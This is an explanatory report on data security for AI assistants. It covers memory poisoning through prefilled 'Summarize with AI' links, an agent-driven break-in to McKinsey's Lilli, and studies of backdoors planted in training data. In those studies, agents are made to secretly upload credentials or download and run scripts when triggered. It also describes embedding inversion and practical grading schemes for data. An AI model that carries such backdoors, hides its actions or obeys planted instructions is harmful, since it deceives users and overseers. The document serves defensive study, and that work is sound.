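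Companies have also tried to write to the memory of other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation. Many sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free software makes the buttons easy to add to a website.

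In these cases the outsider needs no access to the assistant, because the user's click delivers the instruction. Microsoft did not report how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

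A break-in at the consulting firm McKinsey came closest to an attack on a company's internal corpus. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security company CodeWall, describes how CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent against Lilli, the assistant McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research. On February 28, 2026, the agent found 22 access points that required no login. One was vulnerable to SQL injection, a decades-old type of flaw that lets text sent to a website run as a database command. Within two hours, the agent could read and write the whole production database.

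That database held the standing instructions that control how Lilli answers, so an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall also found 3.68 million document chunks, which it describes as readable, but it does not plainly say that the agent could have changed them. It reports no alterations. McKinsey closed the unprotected access points the day after CodeWall reported them. According to ig.technology, McKinsey replied that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that anyone had compromised client data, and that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk.

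CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but write access for someone without an account would be serious regardless. Trust grades would not have helped much if McKinsey had stored them in the same database, since an intruder could have changed the grades along with the text.

None of these accounts identifies a person or company that suffered a loss because of a planted document. Malicious attacks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed, since a wrong answer from an altered file looks like an ordinary mistake unless somebody traces it to its source. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can write to some of these systems, but an organization cannot use them to estimate how often successful attacks occur.

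### Comparing a particular system with the experiments

The more of the questions below an operator answers with yes, the more closely the system resembles the ones in the experiments. The operator can answer several of them by planting a harmless false document in a test copy of the system and asking about it in ordinary words.

- Can an outsider add text that the system will retrieve, whether through a web page, a support ticket, a shared file or an agent's memory?
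- Could that person guess about four of the words in an important question?
- Does the corpus hold only one or two correct documents that answer it?
- Is the answer private or recent, so that the model could not have learned it in training?
- Does a false passage of about 30 words still reach the model after the system has extracted, chunked and ranked it?
- Does the model answer without comparing the passage with another source that the attacker could not also change?
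- Will a person or an agent act on the answer without opening the document behind it?

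## Estimating how few documents can poison a trained model

A document planted in a retrieval corpus has to outrank only the few others on its subject. In training, every document adjusts the same weights, so researchers used to assume that a large amount of clean text would swamp a small amount of poison. They modeled an attacker who controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, about the length of 2,000 novels.

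In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the main evidence against this assumption.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on the usual amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice the usual amount to separate the effect of clean data from that of model size. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and each combination was trained three times with different random seeds.

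A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Then came a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which for a passage of *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | preceding tokens))

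Fluent text has low perplexity because each token is fairly predictable, while gibberish has high perplexity. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a success.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that models start to produce gibberish after being trained on somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they have also been trained on.

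The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poison's share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. In a second experiment, a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

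Writing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The corpora were also small by current standards. *Olmo 3* was pretrained on up to 23 times as many tokens as the largest model here.

Counting by document is also slightly arbitrary. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. That might not work as well as spreading the text across several pages, because in the German experiment the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step.

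### Poisoning a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, and many more organizations build them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of harmless instructions and harmful questions. They paired harmful questions that contained trigger words with compliant answers, and other harmful questions with refusals. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

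A more elaborate backdoor seems to need more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the system date reached 2026, the agent was meant to add a command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning it in its reply. Across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. It became common from about 1,000 examples. Near that boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, and the difference did not show in their training loss.

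The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in those runs, so they are weaker evidence about dilution than the tests by Souly and colleagues, where it varied a hundredfold. Still, both results count against a rule that limits each supplier to a small percentage of a fine-tuning set, because a supplier held to 1% of 100,000 examples can still contribute 1,000.

Reading a random sample is more useful here than it is for pretraining. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one, though they still have to recognize it. In the 260-billion-token corpus, 250 poisoned documents are about a billion tokens apart on average, which would take a person about six years to read without a break.

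### How much survives the rest of training

A document planted in pretraining data has to have an effect that survives the developer's later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples, but they compared only three arrangements and found no clear pattern. They did not test whether any backdoor survived the instruction tuning and safety training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

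Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested instruction tuning with a different kind of poison, short passages that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then checked how often a model rated a sentence favouring the attacker's brand as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. With poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the increases were:

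| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the bias, and it removed more in the larger models. But all of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so it would be risky to extrapolate the trend to that scale.

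The same experiment offers some indirect support for counting poisoned tokens instead of measuring their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at 0.1% poison was trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% was trained on about 2.8 million. Although the shares differed tenfold, the increases before instruction tuning were almost the same, at 18.6 and 17.6 points.

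### Backdoors that make an agent act

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* the first full test of whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent do something dangerous. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, then put each through clean instruction tuning, safety training and practice at command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

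One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". A targeted company's computers could already contain such a path, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

The poisoned documents also came in two styles. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. The prose worked far better. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. A filter for chat transcripts would miss the more effective style.

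Those percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. That suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once against many users, but it makes the backdoor look more dependable than it is. For the prose documents, the results after all training were:

| Trigger | Model size | Poisoned documents | At least once in 32 tries | Per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
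| File path | 0.6 billion | about 500,000 | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | about 500,000 | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | about 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 250 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | about 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 250-document figure from 2025 does not carry over to this attack. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers, and every finished agent scored zero. Their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held far less text than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the gibberish documents, and still had almost no effect. The experiment cannot show whether so few documents failed to plant a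 backdoor or whether later training erased it, because the models could not yet act as agents right after pretraining.

It also does not settle whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. The team planted 50,000 rare-string documents in corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, and the finished agents scored 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% respectively on the 32-try measure. Model size changed along with the corpus, and each figure comes from a single run. Three runs of the full 500,000-document attack on the largest model, differing only in seed, ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

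Larger models were more vulnerable here, the opposite of the pattern for the brand bias after instruction tuning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One possible reason is that clean training doesn't activate a backdoor and so doesn't correct it, whereas every new example can shift a general preference. An operator would probably not notice the backdoor, because the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard tests and issued the command on at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger.

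### When the needed number stays constant and when it grows

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation for the 2025 result. They analyse a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. An attacker adds a trigger of strength *α* to a share *π* of one class of training examples and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only reweigh the features it started with, success depends on *πα*². If it can also learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and success depends on *πα*⁴. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate is therefore

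*α* ∝ *π*^(−1/2) without feature learning

*α* ∝ *π*^(−1/4) with feature learning

When the poisoned share falls a hundredfold, the trigger has to become 10 times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. Modern networks learn features, as in the second case. Tests on synthetic data and small sets of images showed the same advantage for the attacker.

However, the theory does not predict a constant number. With the trigger held fixed, the *πα*⁴ condition requires a fixed share of the data to be poisoned, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow in proportion to the corpus. For 250 documents to still work in a corpus 20 times larger, the trigger would have to be about 2.1 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Perhaps their trigger, an odd string in angle brackets, was already much stronger than necessary. Seddik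 and Seddik explain why clean data dilutes poison less than older analyses predicted, but not why it apparently did not dilute the poison at all in these experiments.

The number of poisoned examples needed grows with the complexity of the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests triggers of up to ten strings, all of which must appear in the prompt. With nine strings, some training runs fell short of the target even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most did. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will set off by accident may therefore have to plant many more examples. In the same experiment, a defender with labelled examples needed about as many as the attacker to learn the trigger rule, which is somewhat reassuring for defenders.

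For general damage to a model, as opposed to a backdoor, the share of poisoned data still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text and found that this damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. In one case of their simplified mathematical model, cutting the share a hundredfold cuts the damage a hundredfold when clean data is plentiful, but only tenfold when there are few clean examples of each thing to be learned. If that carries over to language models, obscure subjects are easier to corrupt, much as they are in retrieval.

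Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists from requests without that name, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

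Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained only on those lists could link German to either one. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which helps the model link German to the name. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a related test that used outdated bird names to give a model a 19th-century manner, 600 poisoned examples mixed with clean ones affected 77% of triggered answers, and 100 affected 8%.

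The effect extends beyond harmless quirks. When the team mixed clean examples with examples of an assistant gaming its grading, the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Pallakonda and colleagues found a related pattern in the agents that learned their backdoor. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, the backdoor almost never activated on ordinary requests in 31 of 36 models, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. An organization that tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

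### Getting the documents into the training set

All these counts refer to documents that reach the model. An attacker on the open web has to plant more, because many will not reach it. Early work looked at sources whose contents an attacker could predict. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues noted that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. They also showed that a malicious edit to Wikipedia could enter a dataset if the attacker made it just before a scheduled snapshot, even if editors removed it soon after. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from that work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

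Wikipedia is a small target, however, with only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind *Olmo 3*. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use the rest of the web by posting comments. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting past each step:

| Step | How the team estimated it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | Looked for comment software on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl | 0.034 |
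| The extracted text includes the comment | Replaced real comments with planted ones and ran a standard text extractor | 0.719 |
| The page survives filtering | Ran the filters used for Dolma 3 | 0.055 |

The filtering step combines three tests. Rules about matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder. Overall,

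0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To end up with 250 poisoned pages, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. That is within reach of automated commenting software.

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section, and an attacker can skip such pages. Based on only the second and third steps, an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 surviving pages.

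Both figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues did not post on live websites, many of which block automated comments or check them first. More importantly, their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters more than the number of pages, matching that experiment would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore more than six million attempts or over 200,000 posted comments. An attacker could write longer comments, but pages of gibberish might pass the quality filter less easily than ordinary prose.

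Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Poisoning through advertisements failed because their content did not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

### Who has tried to poison models

Several groups want to influence what models learn, for different reasons. In 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. It is meant to make unlicensed scraping costly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing millions of articles a year, apparently aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. The companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations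 in assistants' memory had a commercial motive.

According to The Register, activists also started a project called Poison Fountain in January 2026, which asked website owners to feed faulty code to AI crawlers to damage the models trained on it. None of these efforts is known to have planted a working backdoor in a major language model. General sabotage should be harder than planting a backdoor because it depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned.

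Anthropic argues that attackers have always found it harder to get their text into a training set than to produce enough of it. Volunteers who own websites partly solve this problem because they control whole pages and don't need a comment section. If their pages passed the filters as often as the comment pages did, about 4,500 pages would have to be crawled for 250 to pass.

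## Listing the data and grading it for secrecy and trust

An attacker who needs to plant only a few documents can pick the least guarded source a system reads from, and an organization cannot guard a source it has forgotten. The organization therefore starts by listing everything the system can retrieve and everything its models were trained on, then grades each item for secrecy and trust.

### Making the inventory

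A list of shared folders leaves out much of the data that AI systems hold. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists prompts, embeddings, vector stores, the records that agents keep of their own steps, and whatever passes between an agent and its tools. If the shop's returns policy is secret, so is every copy of it, which might include the original file, the extracted text, a set of chunks, a vector for each chunk, a cached answer, a note in an agent's memory and a line in a conversation log.

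The agent's credentials are a better starting point for the inventory than the folders. An administrator can list every account, key and connector (software that links the agent to another service, such as a mailbox), then write down what data each one can access. A mailbox connector, for instance, brings in every email a stranger sends. To check the list, the administrator can ask the system a hundred ordinary questions, log where each retrieved chunk came from, and look for sources missing from the list.

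A useful entry records:

- where the data is, and which named person answers for it
- who can read it, and who can add to it or change it, including outsiders
- which sources it came from, and which copies, vectors and summaries came from it
- its secrecy and trust grades, who set them and when

Microsoft recommends named owners and continuous inventories. *Data Governance and Generative AI* (2025), from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share security information, lists an inventory of data lineage as the third of eight steps. Organizations apparently most often lack the links between originals and copies. According to Elevate Consult's *AI Data Protection in 2026*, lineage records rarely connect embeddings to the documents behind them. The consultancy has an interest in finding such gaps, but an operator can easily check the claim by picking ten vectors and trying to trace each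 one to its file.

Bought models are harder to list because few developers document their training data as fully as *Olmo 3* does, so an entry may have to read "training data unknown". The NSA guidance urges buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate does not cover poison that nobody has found yet.

### FIPS 199 and its three levels of harm

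US federal agencies already have a grading scheme that covers more than secrecy. NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004) requires them to estimate the harm from three kinds of failure: disclosure (a loss of confidentiality), unauthorized change or destruction (a loss of integrity), and interruption of access (a loss of availability). The harm is low if its effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Significant financial loss counts as moderate, for example, and loss of life as high. The result is a set of three grades:

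category = {(confidentiality, level), (integrity, level), (availability, level)}

In one of NIST's examples, an organization's public information is rated low for confidentiality but moderate for integrity and availability. For each of these three properties, a system takes the highest rating of any data it holds. If contract data is rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability, and routine administrative data is rated low for all three, a system that holds both gets the same ratings as the contract data.

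The standard does not cover classified information or national security systems, which have their own rules. Private companies can borrow it, but its integrity level is not a trust grade. The returns policy deserves at least a moderate integrity level because a forged change could cost the shop money. The shop can use that level to decide how carefully to protect the file, but not how far to rely on its current contents. The two are connected when the system uses the data, because an answer that would do serious harm if false should be based only on data with a high trust grade.

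### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised rules for US military computers that held information at several levels of secrecy. Kenneth Biba then devised matching rules for integrity. Both sets of rules compare the grade of a program or person with the grade of a document. With *S* for secrecy and *T* for trust, they are:

| Rules | The program may read if | The program may write if |
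|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | *S*(program) ≥ *S*(document) | *S*(program) ≤ *S*(document) |
| Biba | *T*(program) ≤ *T*(document) | *T*(program) ≥ *T*(document) |

The Bell–LaPadula reading rule bars people from opening files above their clearance. Its writing rule bars a program that has read secrets from copying them into a less secret file. Biba's rules reverse both restrictions and apply them to trust, so a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or alter data more trustworthy than itself.

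Secret information can therefore move only towards more secret places, and trusted information only towards less trusted ones. The formal reason for keeping two labels is that a single scale would combine these rules. If the top grade meant both most secret and most reliable, a program could read and write only at its own grade.

Even with two labels, the strict rules are restrictive. Suppose a shop gives an assistant confidential clearance and high trust. Bell–LaPadula alone would let the assistant read a public web page, and Biba alone would let it post to the shop's public website, but together they forbid both. The assistant can read only highly trusted documents and write only to confidential places, which rules out most of what people want from an assistant.

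Biba also described a looser rule, the low-water mark, which lets a program read less trusted data but then lowers the program's trust grade to match. This suits AI agents fairly well because a web page in an agent's prompt can affect anything the agent does afterwards. An agent that has read a web page could lose its permission to issue refunds until it starts a new session without the page.

### Grading derived data

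Anything made from several sources takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them:

*S*(result) = max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ)

*T*(result) = min(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ)

An answer's sources include the retrieved chunks, the user's question, stored notes and tool results. The rule is conservative because nobody can reliably tell which passage influenced a model's answer.

If an answer takes the lowest trust grade among its retrieved chunks, a small share of untrusted sources can downgrade many answers. If a tenth of retrieved chunks come from untrusted sources and each chunk is drawn independently, an answer based on five chunks has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of including at least one untrusted chunk. For an agent that reads 20 chunks over several searches, the chance is 88%. If the agent then saves its answer to the wiki, later answers that retrieve it inherit the low grade. Without a way to raise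 trust grades and lower secrecy grades, more and more of the corpus drifts towards the lowest trust and highest secrecy.

Security engineers call these corrections endorsement and declassification. A named person checks an item, changes its grade and records the decision. For a saved summary, that person might compare it with the policy manual and raise its trust grade, or delete the customers' names and lower its secrecy grade.

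Combined data sometimes needs a higher secrecy grade than any of its parts. A staff list, a floor plan and a shift rota might each be fairly harmless, but an answer that combines them could reveal to a burglar when one person is alone with the safe. Owners need to be able to set a higher grade for particular combinations.

The rule has two awkward results for trained models. A model fine-tuned on all of a company's files is as secret as the most sensitive one, so only people cleared for every file should query it. That is a good reason to leave sensitive files out of training and have the system retrieve them instead, since it can then check each user's permission. The model also gets the lowest trust grade of anything in its training data. Every answer from a commercial model trained on the open web would therefore be untrusted, even if it drew on good documents, and the grade would no longer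 distinguish one answer from another.

A workable compromise is to decide once whether to accept the model, record that decision, and grade each answer by the text in the prompt. The records should mark this as an exception to the rule. A model can pass ordinary tests and still contain a backdoor, as the pretraining experiments showed.

### Why embeddings keep the secrecy of their text

Nobody can read a vector by eye, so a company might treat its index as less sensitive than its files. Inversion attacks undermine this assumption by guessing the text behind a vector and correcting the guess. The attacker has a stolen vector *e* and can run the same embedding model, *φ*, on other text. They train one small language model to turn a vector into a rough guess and another to improve it. At each step, the second model receives the current guess *x*ₜ, its vector and the remaining error:

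*x*ₜ₊₁ = corrector(*x*ₜ, *φ*(*x*ₜ), *e* − *φ*(*x*ₜ), *e*)

The attack's strong results in 2023, when it was first published, led Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) to check it in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly, slightly more than the original 92%. For passages of about 81 tokens, with a different embedding model, exact recovery fell to 8%, but the guesses still scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the original words. On texts of about 128 tokens from collections that the attack had not trained on, the overlap score was between 36 and 44. Someone who stole an index of ordinary chunks would probably learn each chunk's topic and many of its words, but seldom its exact text.

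Short secrets are more exposed. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of hard ones from vectors made by an OpenAI embedding model.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the method on two newer commercial embedding models, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. They counted a text as recovered if it matched apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces:

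| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts to a chatbot, not patient records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. But the attack used only five rounds of correction and a narrow search, so these rates are not an upper limit. Training the attack for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a serious thief could afford. Some newer attacks do not need to query the target's embedding model, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

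Systems that search scanned pages as images can reveal more, because they store about a thousand vectors per page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, rebuilt pages from the stored vectors alone. The rebuilt pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the numbers, capitalized words and acronyms. When the team used each rebuilt page as a search query, the correct original ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. A second retrieval model leaked less. Pages rebuilt from its vectors still retrieved their originals 70.2% of the time, but they contained fewer of the original words than the most similar public page did.

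Simple protections help, though probably less than they first seem to. Storing a page's vectors in random order cut word recovery to about 8% and correct identification to 3.8%, but identification rose to 93.5% when Liu and colleagues trained a model to restore the order. Merging similar vectors also cut word recovery to about 8%, and they found no way around that. For ordinary text, Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in a vector to eight bits. On one collection, a measure of matching phrases fell from 59 to 19 with no loss of search quality, but on another it fell only from 36 to 27. Their attack model was trained on unrounded vectors, so one trained on rounded vectors might do better.

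None of these protections justifies giving an index a lower secrecy grade than its documents. Elaasar and Lopes likewise conclude that access controls and retention rules for embeddings should suit the source text. The vectors should also take the trust grade of their text, or a lower one if less trusted people or programs can write to the index directly.

### What the official guidance covers

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published ten practices for securing AI data. They divide roughly as follows:

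- For trust, use reliable sources and track provenance, verify that nobody has altered the data in storage or transit, and sign approved revisions digitally.
- For secrecy, classify data and control access to it, encrypt it, store it on certified devices, use privacy-preserving techniques such as masking, and delete it securely.
- For both, use trusted computing infrastructure and repeat risk assessments.

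Under the fifth practice, on classification, organizations should categorize data by its sensitivity and the protection it needs. Outputs should in general be "classified at the same level as the input data", with no separate set of guardrails. This supports inheritance for secrecy, but the practice doesn't cover inputs with different levels or specify whether "input data" includes what the model learned in training. The guidance addresses trust through provenance and signatures rather than a trust grade, so an organization that followed all ten practices could know where every document came from and still have no rule about which ones may support a refund.

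NIST is slowly developing more specific instructions in the form of overlays, which are selections of controls from its security catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. It planned five overlays for AI, including one for language-model assistants and two for agents, and originally aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no public draft. The outline covers predictive AI rather than assistants or agents. The most recent change, on October 20, 2026, was to the project's name, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

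OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, published in August, is finished but less specific. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning that a system can do more than its task requires
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
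7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Poisoning has slipped one place since 2025, when it was fourth. The ranks are a poor guide to how often each risk occurs, because OWASP combines practitioners' votes with data on thousands of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, which is plausible but difficult to test. A separate OWASP catalogue from March 2026 lists 21 risks to data, one of which is poor governance and classification.

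### Grading five sources

Suppose the shop uses three secrecy grades (public, internal and confidential) and three trust grades. High trust means that a named owner approves every change, medium means that only known people or firms can write, and low means that strangers can. Its assistant draws on five sources:

| Source | Who can write | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manual | Policy team, with the owner's approval | Internal | High |
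| Staff wiki | Any employee | Internal | Medium |
| Customer tickets | Anyone with an email address | Confidential | Low |
| Vendor feed of specifications and wholesale prices | The supplier | Confidential | Medium |
| Open web | Anyone | Public | Low |

The tickets are among the most secret and the least trusted data the shop has. The trust grades assume that the data will be used to support statements about products and policy. A ticket is a good record of what the customer wrote, and the supplier is probably the best source on a laptop's weight, but neither is an authoritative source for the returns period.

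An answer takes its grades from whatever the assistant read:

| Text behind the answer | Secrecy | Trust | What the shop might allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manual | Internal | High | Tell staff the returns period and start a refund |
| Policy manual and wiki | Internal | Medium | Tell staff, but leave the refund to a person |
| Policy manual and a ticket | Confidential | Low | Draft a reply for the employee handling that ticket |
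| Vendor feed and open web | Confidential | Low | Draft a price comparison for the buying team |

Customers have only public clearance, so the assistant cannot tell them the returns period from an internal manual. The manual's owner can fix this by publishing the two-page returns policy as a separate item, graded public for secrecy and high for trust.

The second problem is that refund requests arrive as tickets, so the assistant could never start a refund. The shop could have ordinary software pull the order number out of the ticket, look up the purchase date in the sales database, and pass only the date to a fresh session that never sees the customer's text. The date can keep a high grade because it comes from a trusted record. A customer could still quote someone else's order number, so the software must also check that the order belongs to the sender.

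### How grading goes wrong

If a document has no label, the software must assume one. The cautious assumption is the highest secrecy and the lowest trust, but on the first day nearly every document is unlabeled, so this makes the assistant useless. A company can reduce the problem by giving each source a default grade, as in the shop's table, then correcting the grades of individual documents that differ.

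Attackers can also target the labels. The NSA guidance warns that an attacker who modifies metadata puts the AI system at risk, and an intruder who can raise a document's trust grade does not need to change any approved document. FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect system information, such as password files, at the level of the most critical user data, and the same reasoning applies to a table of grades.

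Over-grading for secrecy often comes from labelling whole folders. If 1% of documents are confidential and scattered at random, 63% of folders with 100 documents will contain at least one, and the highest-grade rule makes each of those folders confidential. Real confidential files tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but labelling by document still avoids much of the over-grading. For trust, the dangerous mistake is grading too high. Owners may well rate their own data generously, so it makes sense for somebody else to confirm any high trust grade.

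A label on a file has no effect in the search index if the ingestion program copies only the text. Google describes the classification labels in Drive as "descriptive metadata", which administrators can then use for data protection, audits and retention. Software that checks labels at query time has to be built separately. To test whether the system enforces access restrictions, an administrator can put a harmless marked document in a restricted folder, wait for the system to index it, and ask about it from an account without permission to read it.

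Google also sells automatic labelling, including models that learn from an organization's own examples. Little public evidence shows how accurate such tools are with real company files, and the NIST demonstration of commercial tools used invented ones. Even a good tool can produce poor labels when confidential files are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million files are confidential, and the tool catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9,500 confidential files and 49,500 ordinary ones, so 84% of its "confidential" labels will be wrong, and it will miss 500 confidential files.

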